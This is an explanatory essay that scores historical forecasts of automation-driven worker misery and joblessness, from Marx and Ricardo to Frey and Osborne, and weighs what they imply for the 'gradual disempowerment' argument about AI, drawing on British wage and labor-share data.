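# Failed predictions of worker misery and the end of work, and what they say about AI disempowerment

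## What was predicted, and how to tell whether it came true

Forecasts that machines will make workers poor, or leave them with no work, are nearly as old as the factory. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels published the best-known one in 1848. More followed in the 1960s, when American firms began to run machinery by computer, and in the 1980s, 1990s and 2010s, as computers took on office work and then began to learn from data. The newest forecast, about artificial intelligence (AI), concerns power as well as pay. Some researchers expect "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them in the roles that gave them that influence.

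Skeptics of AI disempowerment say that writers have predicted the end of work for generations, yet most people of working age still have jobs. Others reply that this record has little bearing on AI, because each earlier machine replaced only some human abilities, whereas AI may in time replace nearly all of them. Both sides need to know what the earlier forecasters predicted, and the predictions differed. Some were about wages, some were about jobs, and Marx and Engels also wrote about the ruin of shopkeepers. Most forecasters gave no date for their predictions.

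### Six forecasts

In 1848 Marx and Engels wrote in *Manifesto of the Communist Party* that the modern worker "becomes a pauper" as industry advances, and that small shopkeepers, craftsmen and peasants sink into the class of wage workers. Historians of economics treat these as separate claims, called immiseration and class polarization. Immiseration means that workers' condition worsens as capitalism grows. It is absolute if their living standard falls, and relative if only their share of output falls. Class polarization means that the middle classes shrink until society consists of a few owners and a mass of wage workers. By 1867, in the first volume of *Capital*, Marx had restated the immiseration claim so that it applied whether pay was high or low.

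The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) was a group of mostly American writers, academics and activists, with the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal among its signers. It warned of "cybernation", the combination of computers and self-regulating machines. Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, emphasized mental work. He wrote in 1982 that labor had always been the principal factor of production and that there were reasons to think it would not remain so (quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, 2016). He made the case at more length in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), reprinted on the blog Fabius Maximus (2015).

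Jeremy Rifkin, an American social critic, published *The End of Work* in 1995. *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, estimated which occupations computers could take over. The newest forecast is *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues.

| Year | Who | What people would lose | Cause | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
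| 1848 to 1867 | Marx and Engels; Marx alone in 1867 | Wages and living standards; for small owners, their independence | Machinery and competition, which make labor cheap and skill worthless | No date |
| 1964 | Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution | Jobs, and the incomes that come only through jobs | Computers joined to self-regulating machines | No date, but already under way |
| 1983 | Leontief | Real wages, labor's share of income, and in the end jobs | Computers and robots that take over mental tasks | No date |
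| 1995 | Rifkin | Most jobs in the market economy | Software and robots, in services as well as factories | Within a century |
| 2013 | Frey and Osborne | Jobs: 47 percent of American employment at high risk | Machine learning and mobile robots | Perhaps a decade or two |
| 2025 | Kulveit and colleagues | Power over the economy, culture and the state | AI that replaces people in the roles that gave them influence | No date |

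### Where the idea came from: Ricardo and Keynes

The economic argument that machines can hurt workers as a class, not only those they first displace, goes back to the English economist and member of Parliament David Ricardo. For most of his career, he believed the opposite. He reasoned that if a machine lets the same workers make four times as many stockings but demand only doubles, the stocking makers will lay off some workers. But the capital that paid those workers still exists, and its owners will want to use it to hire people to make something else. Economists now call such processes compensation, meaning that an economy that automates some work creates demand for other human work. In 1819 Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor, according to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*

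Two years later Ricardo retracted this in a chapter on machinery, which he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. The chapter centres on a numerical example. A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes on wages each year. The workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the wage fund and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year he sets half the workers to build a machine. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. After taking his usual £2,000 to live on, he is as rich as before but has only £5,500 to spend on wages. From then on, the firm needs to produce only £7,500 a year to replace that fund and pay him his £2,000. His profit is unchanged, but output has halved and the money for wages has fallen by more than half.

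Ricardo showed that machines could do workers lasting harm, but he did not predict that they would. He wrote that he had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, whereas real inventions arrive gradually and mostly affect where new savings go. Cheaper goods would also let capitalists save more out of the same profit, and with more capital they would hire again. He did not want the state to discourage machines, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home.

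In the chapter, Ricardo gave a theoretical reason for changing his mind. He had wrongly assumed that whenever the income of landlords and capitalists rose, total output must rise too. The usual account, given by Knowable Magazine and drawing on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, credits the power loom. Handloom weavers in the English cotton industry earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806 and under 100 by 1820. The chapter mentions clothiers and cotton manufacturers, but only as further cases of the same arithmetic. Ricardo may well have had the weavers in mind, but he did not mention them, so the loom's influence on him is less certain than the usual account suggests.

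A century later, during the Depression, John Maynard Keynes (1930) warned in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that readers would soon hear a great deal about a new disease, "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it "a temporary phase of maladjustment", though later forecasters used the phrase for a lasting condition. He predicted that in a hundred years the standard of life in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high, and that a fifteen-hour week might be enough to share out the remaining work. His worry about the far future was that ordinary people, bred for generations to strive, would not know what to do with their leisure.

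### Four measures

The weavers' 240 pence is a money wage. To tell how well a weaver ate, we also need to know prices. The **real wage** is the money wage divided by a price index, so it measures what the wage buys. If pay and prices both rise by a tenth, the real wage does not change. The **labor share** is the part of national income that goes to people for their work, while the rest goes to owners of capital and land.

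The real wage can rise while the labor share falls. Marx gave an example in *Wage Labour and Capital*, lectures he delivered to German workers in Brussels in 1847. In a good year, wages might rise by 5 percent and profits by 30. If wages started at 60 and profits at 40 (figures added here for illustration), they would end at 63 and 52, and labor's share would fall from 60 percent to just under 55. With steady prices, the workers would be better off than before, but the owners would have gained more. In *Value, Price and Profit* (1865), Marx described a case in which the real wage stays the same and labor's share still falls. A worker earns three shillings a day and produces three shillings of profit for the employer. Then productivity rises, and the goods that cost the worker three shillings now cost two. If the wage also drops to two shillings, the worker can buy exactly what he bought before,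 but profit rises to four shillings and labor's share falls from a half to a third. A prediction that workers will "lose out" is therefore too vague to test unless the writer says whether he means the real wage or the labor share.

Averages also need care because gains can be uneven. Knowable Magazine cites figures from the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, an American fiscal policy group, in which average household income rose by 95 percent after inflation over four decades. Incomes rose by 38 percent in the lowest group and 165 percent in the highest.

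Two further measures concern jobs. The **unemployment rate** is the number of people who have no job and have recently looked for one, divided by the labor force, which is those people plus everyone with a job. The **employment-to-population ratio** is the number of people with a job divided by the whole adult population. Someone without a job who stops looking is no longer counted in the unemployment rate, but still lowers the employment-to-population ratio because they remain part of the adult population.

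In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, the largest employer automates and dismisses 19 people, who all start looking for work. A year later, none of the town's 23 job seekers has found work, and 20 of them have stopped looking.

| | At work | Looking | Neither | Unemployment rate | Employment-to-population ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 76 | 4 | 20 | 5% | 76% |
| Just after the dismissals | 57 | 23 | 20 | 29% | 57% |
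| A year later | 57 | 3 | 40 | 5% | 57% |

A town can lose a quarter of its jobs and still see its unemployment rate return to where it began, if the people who lost those jobs stop looking for work. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution made this argument about the United States in 1964. Official unemployment had settled around 5.5 percent, and the committee called that figure misleading because discouraged people were leaving the labor force. The official count was 4 million unemployed, but the committee estimated that over 8 million people without work would have liked a job.

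The ratio is also imperfect, because it changes for reasons unrelated to machines. It falls when a population ages or when young people stay in school longer, and it rises when women move from unpaid work at home into paid jobs. Economists often restrict it to people aged 25 to 54 for this reason. Neither figure reflects shorter hours, so both would stay the same if everyone now at work switched to Keynes's fifteen-hour week. All four measures concern income and work, so none measures power directly.

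### Scoring a forecast

The first test of a forecast is whether it got the direction right. If a forecaster said that real wages would fall over some period and they rose, there is little more to check. Size is harder to check because the older texts contain few quantities. The *Manifesto* says that pauperism grows faster than population and wealth, but not by how much. Frey and Osborne did give a number, but their 47 percent is the share of jobs at high risk of automation, not the share that would disappear. A critic who treats it as a forecast of job losses is testing a claim that Frey and Osborne did not make.

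A forecast without a date can never strictly fail, because a defender can always answer "not yet". Sometimes the text implies a rough date. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution wrote that no responsible observer would try to describe the exact pace of cybernation, but it also insisted that it was not speculating about a society three or four generations away and that joblessness was already a problem. It seems fair to hold its forecast to a few decades. Leontief's forecast is harder to date. In the chapter that Fabius Maximus reprints, he argued that the growth of services was masking the displacement of workers by electronics, and would keep doing so until services made up 60, 70 or even 90 percent of output, which is compatible with many years of high employment.

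A forecaster can also be right by accident, so it matters whether the stated cause produced the outcome. Leontief expected wages to fall because computers would do mental work. If wages had fallen because of a trade war instead, he would have been right about the direction, but his reasoning would have gained no support. It is more damaging to a forecaster's reasoning if the machines spread as expected and the harm doesn't follow, because that counts against the claim that the machines would cause the harm.

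Finally, many forecasts are conditional, and nobody can test them until the condition is met. Keynes said that the economic problem might be solved within a hundred years, assuming no important wars and no important increase in population. The Second World War began nine years later, so that claim can't be tested under the conditions he set. He attached no such condition to his prediction that living standards would rise four to eight times, so anyone can check it in 2030. The committee of 1964 expected misery if society left cybernation to ordinary market forces, so later welfare programs might explain an absence of misery, though they would not explain an absence of joblessness.

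Checking a prediction's conditions matters most when the prediction is about AI. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Knowable Magazine that AI able to perform any cognitive task could displace workers widely and push wages down sharply, unless governments step in. His prediction depends mainly on the arrival of general AI, meaning AI able to do nearly every task that people do for pay, including the new tasks that automation creates. Steady wages do not refute his prediction as long as no such system exists.

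A condition can become an excuse for a failed forecast. But a forecaster who says that the condition already holds, or soon will, has made a second forecast, which can be scored in the ordinary way. In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution cited the US secretary of labor, Willard Wirtz, for the claim that new machines had, on average, skills equivalent to a high school diploma. Its members thought that the kind of machine their forecast depended on was already on the factory floor.

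## Three views of what the record says about AI

The committee was wrong to repeat the claim that the factory machines of 1964 had the skills of a high school graduate. Few people would now defend that claim, but those who reject it disagree about what the mistake means for AI.

Some writers see a long run of false alarms and expect the AI forecast to be another (the false-alarm argument). Others accept that the alarms were false, but think AI is so much more general than earlier machines that the old results are no guide to it (the generality argument). Still others deny that the alarms were all false (the mixed-record argument). The false-alarm and mixed-record arguments conflict about the past. The generality argument is mainly about the future, so it is compatible with either account.

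### The false-alarm argument

In its usual form, the argument runs as follows:

1. For generations, writers have warned that machines would soon leave large numbers of people without work.
2. Each time, they gave a reason why the latest machines were different from earlier ones.
3. Each time they were wrong, because new work appeared for the people whom the machines displaced.
4. Nobody has shown that AI will stop new work from appearing.
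5. So the warnings about AI will probably turn out to be wrong as well.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favors free markets, gives a combative version. It begins with headlines from 2015 and 2016 that resemble today's. The Telegraph said robots might shatter the global economic order within a decade, The Atlantic predicted a world without work, and Forbes said robots would take all the jobs and create no new ones.

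Numerical forecasts did no better. In 2015 the research firm Gartner predicted that automation would take a third of all jobs within ten years. In 2016 Ethan Mollick, an AI expert, bet the economist Rob Seamans that robots would take half the jobs in warehousing and storage within ten years, which would have left about 450,000. The industry now employs about 1.8 million people, double the number when the bet was made. Also in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would take over the field within five years. Radiologists in the United States now earn over $500,000 on average and are still in demand.

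Older forecasts illustrate premise 2. The committee of 1964, Leontief and Rifkin each reasonably pointed to work that earlier machines could not do. Anyone who says today that AI differs from every earlier machine can expect to be asked why this is a better reason than the earlier forecasters had.

Failed forecasts mean little unless one knows why they failed, so the argument depends mostly on premise 3. The R Street Institute appeals to the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century English economist who noticed that when people learn to use a resource more efficiently, they often use more of it, because lower costs raise demand. If software halves the price of a contract, clients may order so many more contracts that law firms need as many people as before. On this account, machines cannot use up all the work, because human wants have no limit and the amount of work is therefore not fixed.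 The institute cites a 2020 commission at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which reported that 63 percent of jobs in 2018 had titles that did not exist in 1940.

It also has an explanation for why the warnings continue if they are always wrong, which is that pessimism sells and forecasters face no consequences for their mistakes. Gartner, for example, is bigger than ever. But the institute's list of failed predictions wrongly includes Frey and Osborne's 47 percent figure, which was never a prediction of job losses. The institute also points out that employment grew in most of the occupations they thought most exposed, which is a fairer test of their work.

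The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at past job losses rather than failed forecasts. It finds no case in which new technology put large numbers of people out of work for a long time. The article's explanation is that technology destroys jobs slowly when the world's leading economy grows slowly. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, found that output per person in that economy has never grown faster than about 2.5 percent a year since 1300. The article's main example is farming. The share of English workers in agriculture has fallen steadily since the 16th century without ever collapsing, and after Americans invented the modern tractor, the farm workforce took generations to shrink.

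Faster change did not hurt workers either, according to The Economist. In the middle of the 20th century, employment sometimes shifted between American industries and occupations more than twice as fast as today, and people remember those years for rising wages. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, has shown that innovation raised living standards over the long run far beyond what the worriers of each generation imagined. His finding covers centuries, so it is compatible with bad decades along the way.

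People who share this reading of history can still give opposite advice. The R Street Institute wants governments to remove barriers to business and warns that preparing for the wrong shock will make it harder to adapt. The Economist says only that AI-driven mass unemployment would be unprecedented but could still happen. In an editorial the same week, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse*, the magazine repeats that technological progress has never in modern history hurt overall demand for human labor. It still urges governments to build a safety net now, because "history is not always a good guide to the future".

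### The generality argument

The holders of this argument mostly accept premises 1 to 3 above. They reject premise 4, and their case has this form:

1. Earlier machines made people more productive or took over narrow tasks, and left the remaining tasks to people.
2. Displaced workers found new jobs because there was always work that machines could not do.
3. AI may come to do nearly all cognitive tasks, including the new ones that automation creates.
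4. If it does, displaced workers will have little work to move into that AI cannot also do.
5. So the survival of work through earlier waves of automation is weak evidence that it will survive AI.

A reference class is the set of past cases that forecasters use to estimate a new one. The false-alarm argument's reference class is looms, tractors and office computers, and on this view AI does not belong in it. Quartz (2026) makes this argument but grants that past waves of automation created more jobs than they removed. On this view, history cannot show what happens when a technology targets the abilities that kept people necessary in every earlier wave.

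*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with the calculator, which took over arithmetic but left people to choose the sums and interpret the answers. AI systems increasingly do those tasks too. The paper takes the underlying idea from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who wrote in 2018 of "worker-replacing technological change". Machines that do the full range of human mental work could shrink the role of human labor in the economy, rather than only moving people from one kind of job to another.

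Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives more reasons in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, summarizes them. Amodei argues that earlier technologies improved over decades, affected particular sectors and left people obvious things to do, such as loading raw materials or running the new machine. By contrast, he says, AI has improved greatly in a few years and threatens junior staff in many fields at once, and developers keep fixing its weaknesses. He thinks AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, and he would bet against new jobs fully making up the loss. Because this forecast has a date, it should be possible to check it by the early 2030s.

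Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* paraphrases Amodei's essay as saying that AI is a general substitute for labor, because the jobs that would normally appear after a wave of automation are the kind of mental work that AI also does well. If so, changing professions would be of little use.

AI models went from mediocre to very strong at programming, and Amodei sees the same improvement happening in other white-collar work. Whether people lose out might then depend on their general ability, whatever their trade. Amodei sells the product he is describing, and the editorial that the Hindustan Times reprinted notes that AI bosses have reason to talk up its disruptiveness, so his argument should be judged on its merits and not on his authority.

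So far this concerns jobs. Kulveit and colleagues extend it to power in six claims, which come to this in plainer words:

1. Large systems such as economies and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They act on them openly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human labor and thought.
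3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems influence one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift, people may end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

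Most of the argument depends on the second claim. Farmers, shippers and baristas serve a coffee buyer because she has money, and she has money mainly because she can do useful work. States also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need did much to bring about public schooling and wider political rights. They cite "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue, as examples of what happens when a state depends less on its citizens. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order, but a government with automated police and soldiers would not face that risk.

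This could happen without any AI system plotting against people. Companies that insist on close human oversight would lose business to those that don't, and governments would fear falling behind their rivals. The obvious remedies can also backfire. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people have money again, but they depend on a state that no longer relies on their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, terms that resemble the two kinds of immiseration. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth or grow richer, but their share of influence shrinks. Labor's share of income falls toward zero, and people live on investments or public payments in an economy that looks prosperous. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more and finer art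 than ever but have little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The Hindustan Times editorial describes much the same mechanism and compares people to horses in the age of the car.

The paper gives mechanisms and historical comparisons for all this, but no probability or date. Its account of the past is close to the skeptics'. Kulveit and colleagues note that labor's share of American output has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. They take this as a sign that the economy has always needed people, and their main worry is that it may stop needing them.

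### The mixed-record argument

Other writers dispute the history. Their argument is less tidy, because it brings together people who do not all share a view of AI:

1. Machines did lasting harm to some large groups of workers, much as forecasters had said.
2. Where workers recovered, new jobs were only part of the reason, and laws and institutions had to change as well.
3. Some other forecasters described the effects of machines that did not exist yet, so they were early and not simply wrong.
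4. So the past is not a clean run of failures, and nobody can infer from such a run that the AI forecast will fail.

The handloom weavers are the standard case for premise 1. Tawil, citing work by Acemoglu and Johnson, notes that employment in weaving fell sharply along with the weavers' wages. The economic historian Robert Allen popularized the term "Engels' pause" for the decades when the British economy grew and workers' wages lagged behind. Benjamin Schneider has studied the hand spinners who lost their work to machines.

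An example in Tawil shows how such harm can arise from ordinary technology. A shop replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to watch over them. Output per worker goes up and three jobs disappear. Machine scanning doesn't lead customers to buy more groceries, so the shop has no reason to rehire the cashiers. Ricardo's stocking makers lost their jobs in the same way. Whether the cashiers find other work depends on the rest of the economy, where the kiosks have done little to create jobs.

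Acemoglu and Johnson stress politics. Acemoglu argues that workers share the gains from new technology only when institutions and policies steer the gains toward them. If so, the good outcomes that the skeptics list depended on institutions and policies that a later generation could fail to provide. Tawil reports that those most alarmed about AI have a related fear, because American policymakers did a poor job of protecting, retraining or compensating workers who lost out to robots and foreign trade, and current policy is to speed up AI.

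Acemoglu and Johnson were among the nearly 200 economists and AI researchers who signed *We Must Act Now*, a June 2026 statement warning that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster. Both had resisted such warnings for years, according to Mint's *AI-driven job displacement*. A month before the statement, Acemoglu had said that aggregate figures showed no material effect of AI on employment. He therefore probably signed because of what he thinks AI may become, rather than its effect on jobs so far.

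Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots* (2015) gives the best-known version of premise 3, arguing that the 1964 memorandum on the triple revolution was premature. On this view, the committee was right about where computers were heading but expected the effects several decades too soon. One could defend Leontief in the same way, since his forecast allowed for a long delay.

These two lines of defense need different kinds of support. The weavers' losses are in the past, and historians can measure them. But most of the forecasters wrote about workers in general, and ruin in one trade is compatible with gains in most others, so anyone defending them has to show that the harm was widespread as well as severe. The claim that the committee's forecast was premature is harder to establish, because it depends on what happens next. Ford will have been right about the committee if AI puts most people out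 of work, and otherwise the committee was just wrong. Until we know, calling its forecast premature assumes much of what the generality argument is meant to prove, which is that later machines will do what those of 1964 could not.

The mixed-record argument is also less reassuring than it may seem when its holders credit politics with rescuing workers. Workers gained political power by striking and refusing to serve, which worked because employers and states needed them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that influence comes from being needed, general AI would weaken the means by which earlier workers recovered.

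### Five questions on which they part

Much of the quarrel comes down to five questions. A person's answer to one of them does not settle the others.

1. Did the old forecasts fail? The answer depends on whom one counts and for how long. The R Street Institute mostly looks at employment about ten years after each warning. Someone who looks at a single trade, or at Britain from 1790 to 1840, gets a gloomier result. Cause matters as well. The Economist accepts that British real wages barely rose in those fifty years, but it blames war and tariffs on grain, which made food expensive. If it is right, a forecaster who expected machines to hold wages down got the wages right for the wrong reason.

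2. Why did human work survive? Perhaps it survived because human wants are endless, or perhaps because machines could not do most of what people do. Both explanations fit the past, since both conditions held throughout it, and the R Street Institute in fact uses both. Besides the Jevons paradox it cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that many things people find easy are among the hardest to automate. The two explanations come apart once machines can do nearly everything. Endless wants ensure that there will be more to do, but they do not ensure that a person will be the one to do it. Slow diffusion, the explanation in The Economist, would give workers time without telling them where they will end up. Survival may not be enough, either. The editorial in the Hindustan Times expects the market to keep finding uses for people, but sees no guarantee about what those uses will pay.

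3. How general is AI, and how general will it become? Amodei's forecast is about white-collar work, and Kulveit and colleagues write of nearly all cognitive tasks. General AI would also have to lay bricks. Tawil thinks that construction workers, food service workers, therapists and judges are probably safe for the immediate future, so displaced office workers might have somewhere to go, though perhaps not to jobs that suit them. He also separates the "alarmed", who expect AI to do most white-collar tasks within about a decade, from the "patient", such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect unreliable systems and slow-moving firms to spread the change over several decades or more. A patient reader could accept every step of the generality argument and deny only that its condition will hold soon.

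4. Is losing power a different matter from losing wages? Amodei suggests, in a passage that Fortune (2026) quotes, that companies might one day pay employees long after they have stopped providing economic value in the traditional sense, and he wants governments to redistribute wealth through taxes. That could solve the problem of income. It would leave people living on the goodwill of whoever pays them, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment. If so, steady or rising incomes are poor evidence that people still have influence. But the two forecasts are not independent. In the paper, people lose influence largely because they lose their roles, so good evidence that human work will survive AI would remove much of the reason to expect disempowerment. People who lose jobs can also keep a good deal of power. The editorial in the Hindustan Times estimates that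 Chinese competition cost perhaps 2 million Americans their jobs between 1999 and 2011, about as many as lose them in a typical month, and credits the resulting anger with helping to elect a president.

5. How much does a record of failure prove? Less than its length suggests, if the failures share a source. The R Street Institute says itself that many of its headlines drew on a single Oxford report, so a dozen frightened newspapers may amount to one test. And none of the old cases tests what happens under general AI, because nobody has had it. Good years beforehand would not be decisive, since in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues sketch, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Still, clever people have given plausible reasons why their own machines were different and have been wrong, which is a reason to ask for more than plausibility now. The Economist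 names some signs that would count against its own position: American output per person growing faster than Gordon's 2.5 percent while real wages stay weak, a jump in profits, and heavy job losses in many industries at once. It expects any such losses to show up first in a recession, when firms have to make radical changes to survive.

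## Marx's forecasts of worker misery and class polarization

Marx's forecasts have had longer to come true than any of the later ones, and historians have argued for much of that time about whether they did. Most of the evidence is British. Marx used England as his main example because he thought capitalist production had fully developed nowhere else, and British records of wages and prices predate the first cotton mills.

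### Three claims and their dates

The *Manifesto* of 1848 claimed that workers would grow poorer in absolute terms. Marx and Engels reasoned that labor is a commodity, and that its price, like that of any other commodity, equals its cost of production. For labor, that cost is what a worker needs to stay alive and raise children. In their account, machinery takes the skill out of the work, so the cost includes nothing beyond subsistence, and wages fall nearly everywhere to the same low level. Hours also lengthen, the pace of work quickens, and unions win only occasional, temporary victories.

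The claim about shares is slightly older. It appears in *Wage Labour and Capital*, which Marx wrote in December 1847 and published in 1849. Besides giving the example of a good year in which profits outgrow wages, Marx compares the worker to the owner of a small house who is content until someone builds a palace next door. Even if the house grows, its owner will still feel cramped if the palace grows faster. So Marx held both claims from the beginning, rather than retreating from the absolute claim to the relative one when wages started to rise.

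Marx predicted class polarization even earlier, writing in his manuscripts of 1844 that society must split into property owners and propertyless workers. The *Manifesto* explains how this would happen. Small tradesmen and peasants have too little capital to compete with large firms, new methods make the craftsman's skill worthless, and even doctors and lawyers become paid employees. *Capital* adds that larger firms undersell smaller ones and take them over, and that banks speed this up by lending to the larger firms.

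Wages can rise while labor's share of output falls, so the relative claim can hold when the absolute one fails. Suppose that output per worker rises from 100 to 200 and the wage rises from 60 to 90. The wage has grown by 50 percent, so there is no absolute immiseration, but labor's share has fallen from 60 percent to 45 percent and the owners' part has grown from 40 to 110. The wage would have had to reach 120 for labor to keep its share, and to fall below 60 for the absolute claim to hold. The example does not test class polarization, because it leaves out how many people are workers and how many are owners.

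### Why Marx expected wages to stay low

In *Capital*, Marx begins by accepting the optimists' argument. If capitalists reinvest their profits and keep buying labor and machines in the same proportions, demand for workers grows as fast as capital. Eventually demand exceeds supply, and wages rise.

He then argues that a growing share of each new investment goes on machines and materials and a shrinking share on wages, because firms compete on price and better machinery lets them sell for less. In Marx's example, a capital of £6,000, half of it spent on wages, triples to £18,000, of which only a fifth is spent on wages. Spending on wages therefore rises by 20 percent, from £3,000 to £3,600, while capital grows by 200 percent. In addition, owners of older factories lay people off when they replace worn-out equipment with machines that need fewer workers.

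Marx calls the people left without steady work the industrial reserve army. It includes factory hands whom employers hire in good years and dismiss in bad ones, boys whom the mills discharge when they grow up, farm laborers about to leave for the towns, and people who do irregular and badly paid work at home. Their competition forces those who have jobs to accept longer hours, which leaves fewer jobs for others.

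In a boom the reserve shrinks and wages rise. But higher wages cut into profits, so employers either invest less until wages come down or buy machines. Marx says that English farmers bought machines in the 1850s, after laborers had left for the railways, the mines and the army, and weekly pay in Wiltshire had gone up from seven shillings to eight. Soon the farmers had more laborers than they needed.

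Marx also rejected the argument, which Ricardo had abandoned, that the capital freed by a machine will employ workers elsewhere. He replied that new capital would have employed people anyway. If it employs a hundred people in the year that machines displace a hundred, capital has grown but the demand for labor has not, and growth that might have raised wages has only replaced the lost jobs.

On this account, whether wages stay low depends on whether the number of people looking for work grows faster than the wage fund. In the £6,000 example the wage fund still grows by a fifth, so wages will rise unless the number of people looking for work grows by more than that. Marx gives reasons why it should, but doesn't estimate how much it will grow. He also says that many circumstances modify the law in practice, but declines to analyze them.

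### British wages from 1780 to 1900

The best-known figures come from Robert Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent but the real wage rose by only 12 percent, with no growth at all from 1800 to 1830. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. Allen estimates that labor's share of income fell from about 60 percent in the late 18th century to around half in the middle of the 19th, and was back at its old level by about 1900.

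When Engels published his book on the condition of the English working class in 1845, he was therefore describing the end of a long standstill in wages. By the time *Capital* came out, wages had been rising for some years. The absolute claim fails even in the decades most favorable to it, since wages stagnated but did not fall. Allen's figures fit the relative claim well until the middle of the century and badly after that.

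Charles Feinstein calculated the 12 percent figure by dividing manual workers' average earnings by an index of their cost of living. Historians who use other wage records or price indexes get higher figures, which Crafts (2020) collects in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*.

| Estimate | Rise in the real wage, 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's earnings with Allen's price index | 18% |
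| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Crafts also thinks that Allen's figure of 46 percent for output per worker should have been 39, and he gets 38 from newer data. If Gregory Clark is right, then, wages grew faster than output during the decades of the pause, and workers were the main winners of the industrial revolution. Allen rejects this. He accepts some of Clark's price series as improvements on Feinstein's but thinks others are worse, and an index built from the best of both comes out much closer to Feinstein's. He finds a pause even with Clark's wages, though a milder one. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer Clark's wage data either. Real wages rise in all four estimates, so the choice hardly matters for a test of absolute immiseration.

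Allen mentions research by Hans-Joachim Voth suggesting that the working year grew longer, but he does not adjust for it. Part of the growth in output per worker, and perhaps in earnings, may therefore have come from extra days of work.

### Why the price index matters

Crafts accepts Allen's slow wage growth but denies that labor's share fell. Both can be true. If output per worker grows faster than the real wage, someone other than the workers must get the difference, but not necessarily the employer.

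Suppose a weaver makes 20 yards of cloth a week, which sells for a shilling a yard, and earns 10 shillings. Ignoring the cost of yarn, he gets half the value of what he produces. A better loom then doubles his output to 40 yards, and competition halves the price to sixpence, so the gain goes to people who buy cloth. The week's cloth still sells for 20 shillings, and he still earns 10. He spends his wages on bread, so if its price has not changed, he eats no better despite making twice as much cloth. Comparing the bread he buys with the cloth he makes would suggest that his share had halved, but he still gets half the value of the cloth.

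The real wage is the right measure of living standards, then, but to measure labor's share one should divide the wage by the prices of what workers make, which gives what economists call the product wage. Crafts writes the share as

labor share = wL / pY = (w / p) / (Y / L),

where w is the money wage, L the number of workers, p the price of output and Y the quantity of output. The share therefore falls only if the product wage, w / p, grows more slowly than output per worker, Y / L.

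Britain in these years was in much the same position as the weaver, because the price of the cotton goods it exported was falling fast. Between 1801 and 1840, the quantity of imports that a given quantity of exports could buy fell by more than 40 percent. Allen had no good price index for British output as a whole, but Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published one in 2015. Crafts used it to produce the following comparison, in which every series starts at 100 in 1770.

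| Year | Output per worker | Wage at consumer prices | Wage at product prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 104.2 |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 112.2 |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 139.8 |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 167.1 |

By 1840 the wage at consumer prices had fallen well behind output per worker, but the wage at output prices (the product wage) had nearly kept up. Crafts therefore puts labor's share at 56 percent in 1800, 59 percent in 1840 and 60 percent in 1860, while Allen's figures for the same years are 56, 49 and 44 percent. In Crafts's estimates, the share rose over the first half of the 19th century, though it fell from 61 percent in 1770 to 56 percent in 1800, and from 65 percent to 60 percent in the 1850s.

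Allen had checked whether changes in relative prices were misleading him by repeating the calculation in money terms. Labor's share still fell, from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841, but this fall is smaller and relies on older estimates of national income. Allen's own later work also weakens his case, and the evidence now leans toward Crafts. In 2019 Allen used social tables, in which writers of the period estimated the number and income of people in each class. Crafts reports that the tables give a labor share of 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846.

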